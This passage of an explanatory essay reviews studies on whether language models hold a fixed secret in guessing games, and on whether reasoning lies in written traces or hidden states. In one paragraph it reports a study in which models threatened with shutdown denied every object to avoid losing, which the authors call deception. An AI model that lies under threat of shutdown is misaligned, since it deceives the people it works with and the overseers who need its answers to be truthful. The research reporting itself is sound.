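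At a temperature of 0.1, the same GPT-4o version answered yes to 7 in about 90 per cent of trials and to all the other numbers combined in 9 per cent, almost as if it always had 7 in mind. A model that answered yes only to 7 would satisfy the equation without any memory of having chosen it.

Reasoning models did no better overall, with sums ranging from about 0 to 0.64. The acknowledgement had the same wording in every trial, which suggests the researchers supplied it. If so, these models never had a turn when they could pick a number and write it in a trace.

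In a second test, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. Only 13.5 per cent of trials finished without a contradiction. They attribute this mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object, but telling the model its object at every step raised the figure only to 21 per cent, and adding the correct rankings of objects by weight, size and so on raised it to 27.5 per cent. Most of the failures must have another cause, such as errors in comparing objects.

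Their third test was a mind-reading trick. The model had to think of four numbers, then follow instructions to repeat, move and discard some of them. The procedure guarantees that the last remaining number equals one the player set aside earlier. Models that answered directly got matching numbers in 0 to 26 per cent of trials, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in all 150 trials. Huang and colleagues explain that reasoning models succeed by writing the numbers down. A model could wait until the last turn to choose and write down four numbers, then work through all the steps, so its success doesn't show that it had numbers in mind from the beginning.

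### Hangman and a game by voice

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps a fixed secret. The model chose a word and answered guesses about its letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked about a different candidate, out of five that fitted all the clues. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. In a second task, the secret was an illness, and the model played a patient for a medical student to diagnose.

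The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed, first with only the visible conversation as input and then with its private reasoning traces kept between turns:

| Model | Hangman, visible text only | Hangman, traces kept | Diagnosis, visible text only | Diagnosis, traces kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
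| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

A short private note that the model rewrote each turn usually worked about as well as the full traces and used about a tenth of the text. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, did not help with hangman, presumably because the word was never in the conversation.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model restricted to the visible conversation can't both leave its secret undetermined and always answer consistently with it. If two words fit the conversation so far, some guess requires a different reply for each. The model's reply distribution depends only on the conversation, so it can't be right for both words. The proof further assumes that the secret can vary while the conversation stays the same. A model that chose "jazz" in every game would never contradict itself and would need no private memory.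 Its secret would be fixed by a general tendency, as with the GPT-4o version that favoured 7.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played their number game five times against ChatGPT Voice, in Turkish. Each time, it said that it had picked a number but contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but it rejected that guess. When the researchers gave up and asked for the number, in four games it gave one that contradicted at least four of its earlier answers. In the fifth, it said that it had forgotten the number.

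Five games on one account are a small sample, but the contradictions are clear. They count against a single secret, and also against a range of consistent candidates, since a host that always drew from the numbers still possible would never contradict itself. By comparing the games with simulations, Kocakir and Ugurdag estimate that ChatGPT Voice was consistent with its earlier answers on well under 80 per cent of turns. For this game, "superposition" is a better description of an ideal player without a secret than of the model.

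Contrary to their conclusion, a number the model never wrote down could leave a trace in the hardware, because the stored keys and values could contain a choice that the network had derived from the conversation. The keys and values couldn't contain a choice that differed between two identical conversations.

### When the model can write the secret down

One apparent counterexample agrees with the hangman games in which models kept their private traces. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B choose objects from short lists, such as pen, pencil and marker. They then copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy. Without any threat, none of the models denied every object. But the instructions required each reply to begin with a field naming the selected object, and the model received its earlier replies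 as input, so it could read its choice.

When the instructions also said that losing would mean being shut down, Gemini denied every object in 26.7 per cent of games and Qwen in 42 per cent. Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception. That reading is more reasonable here than in an ordinary guessing game, where a model that denied every option might have had nothing to lie about.

Whether a product can keep a secret depends partly on its software. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that many systems delete the reasoning trace after each turn, while newer Claude models keep earlier traces by default and OpenAI lets developers feed them back in. The same network could therefore have a fixed secret in one product and none in another. It is hard to say whether such a secret belongs to the model's mind or to its notes. This question usually doesn't arise for people who write a number on a slip of paper,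 because they could also have remembered it.

### Whether the reasoning is in the trace or in the hidden states

The hangman games make the trace look essential, while the experiments on hints and early commitment suggest that much of the work happens elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three hypotheses about what mainly produces a model's reasoning:

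- **H1:** the sequence of hidden states that carry intermediate results, with the trace as only a partial view of it.
- **H2:** the written trace itself.
- **H0:** the additional computation that writing more tokens allows, whatever the tokens contain.

The three hypotheses predict different results when researchers intervene. If H2 is right, changing the meaning of a written step should change the answer more than other interventions do. If H0 is right, meaningless text of the same length should help about as much as real reasoning. An earlier study found that filler tokens preserved much of the benefit on some tasks. If H1 is right, changing the hidden states should alter the answer even when the trace is missing or misleading.

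Wang favours H1 as a starting assumption. Traces often omit what influenced an answer, hidden states can indicate an answer before the text does, and steering a few internal features can improve reasoning without a written trace. H0 explains why more computation helps, but not why particular hidden states matter so much.

Wang also compared methods based on each hypothesis at matched computing costs, using three models:

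| Test | Best kind of method | Lead over the runner-up (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (school maths) | Changing hidden states | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | Written traces | 2.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | More computation | 3.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | No clear winner | 0.6 |

On the school maths problems, corrupting the trace while keeping the relevant hidden states did 4.9 points less damage than the reverse. On HotpotQA, it did 1.9 points more. Both differences are small, and Wang had assigned each test to a hypothesis in advance. Success in the HotpotQA set-up depended on a written plan for finding facts, so the text was bound to matter there. The paper's title therefore makes a stronger claim than its conclusion, which allows that the answer may vary by kind of task. Wang would abandon H1 as the default if experiments with equal computation repeatedly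 showed that changing the text had more effect than changing hidden states, or that extra computation alone explained the gains.

The strongest evidence that Wang accepts for the trace comes from systems that force the answer to depend on it, for example by having a separate program run the written steps. There is also evidence from systems without this constraint. When Hao and colleagues began a trace with a decision to leave Einstein out of a list, his name usually disappeared from the answers. Qwen3-4B also did much worse on maths problems without a trace, though the missing computation could explain some of the drop.

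When a model samples one token instead of another, such as "factoring" instead of "formula", the result reaches later steps only as a written token. A sequence of hidden states that runs over many tokens therefore passes through the written trace at every step. This makes the trace part of the process even where it describes that process poorly, much as the figures written down during a long multiplication are part of the calculation but don't explain how the person knew their times tables.

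H1 also does not directly support the idea of many simultaneous thoughts. Hidden states could carry a single line of reasoning that the text reflects poorly, and several lines of reasoning could equally well alternate in a trace.

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts model of consciousness, many processes in the brain interpret events in parallel. No version of a thought has to be the official one, and there is no single place where a final version appears. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, compares this with an "auction of ideas" in which parts of a network, such as attention heads, compete to shape the output. Karpowicz presents the comparison as speculation, and the paper's proofs don't depend on it. These parts are also different from rival continuations, because two attention heads can support the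 same answer for different reasons, and one head can raise the probability of several incompatible answers at once.
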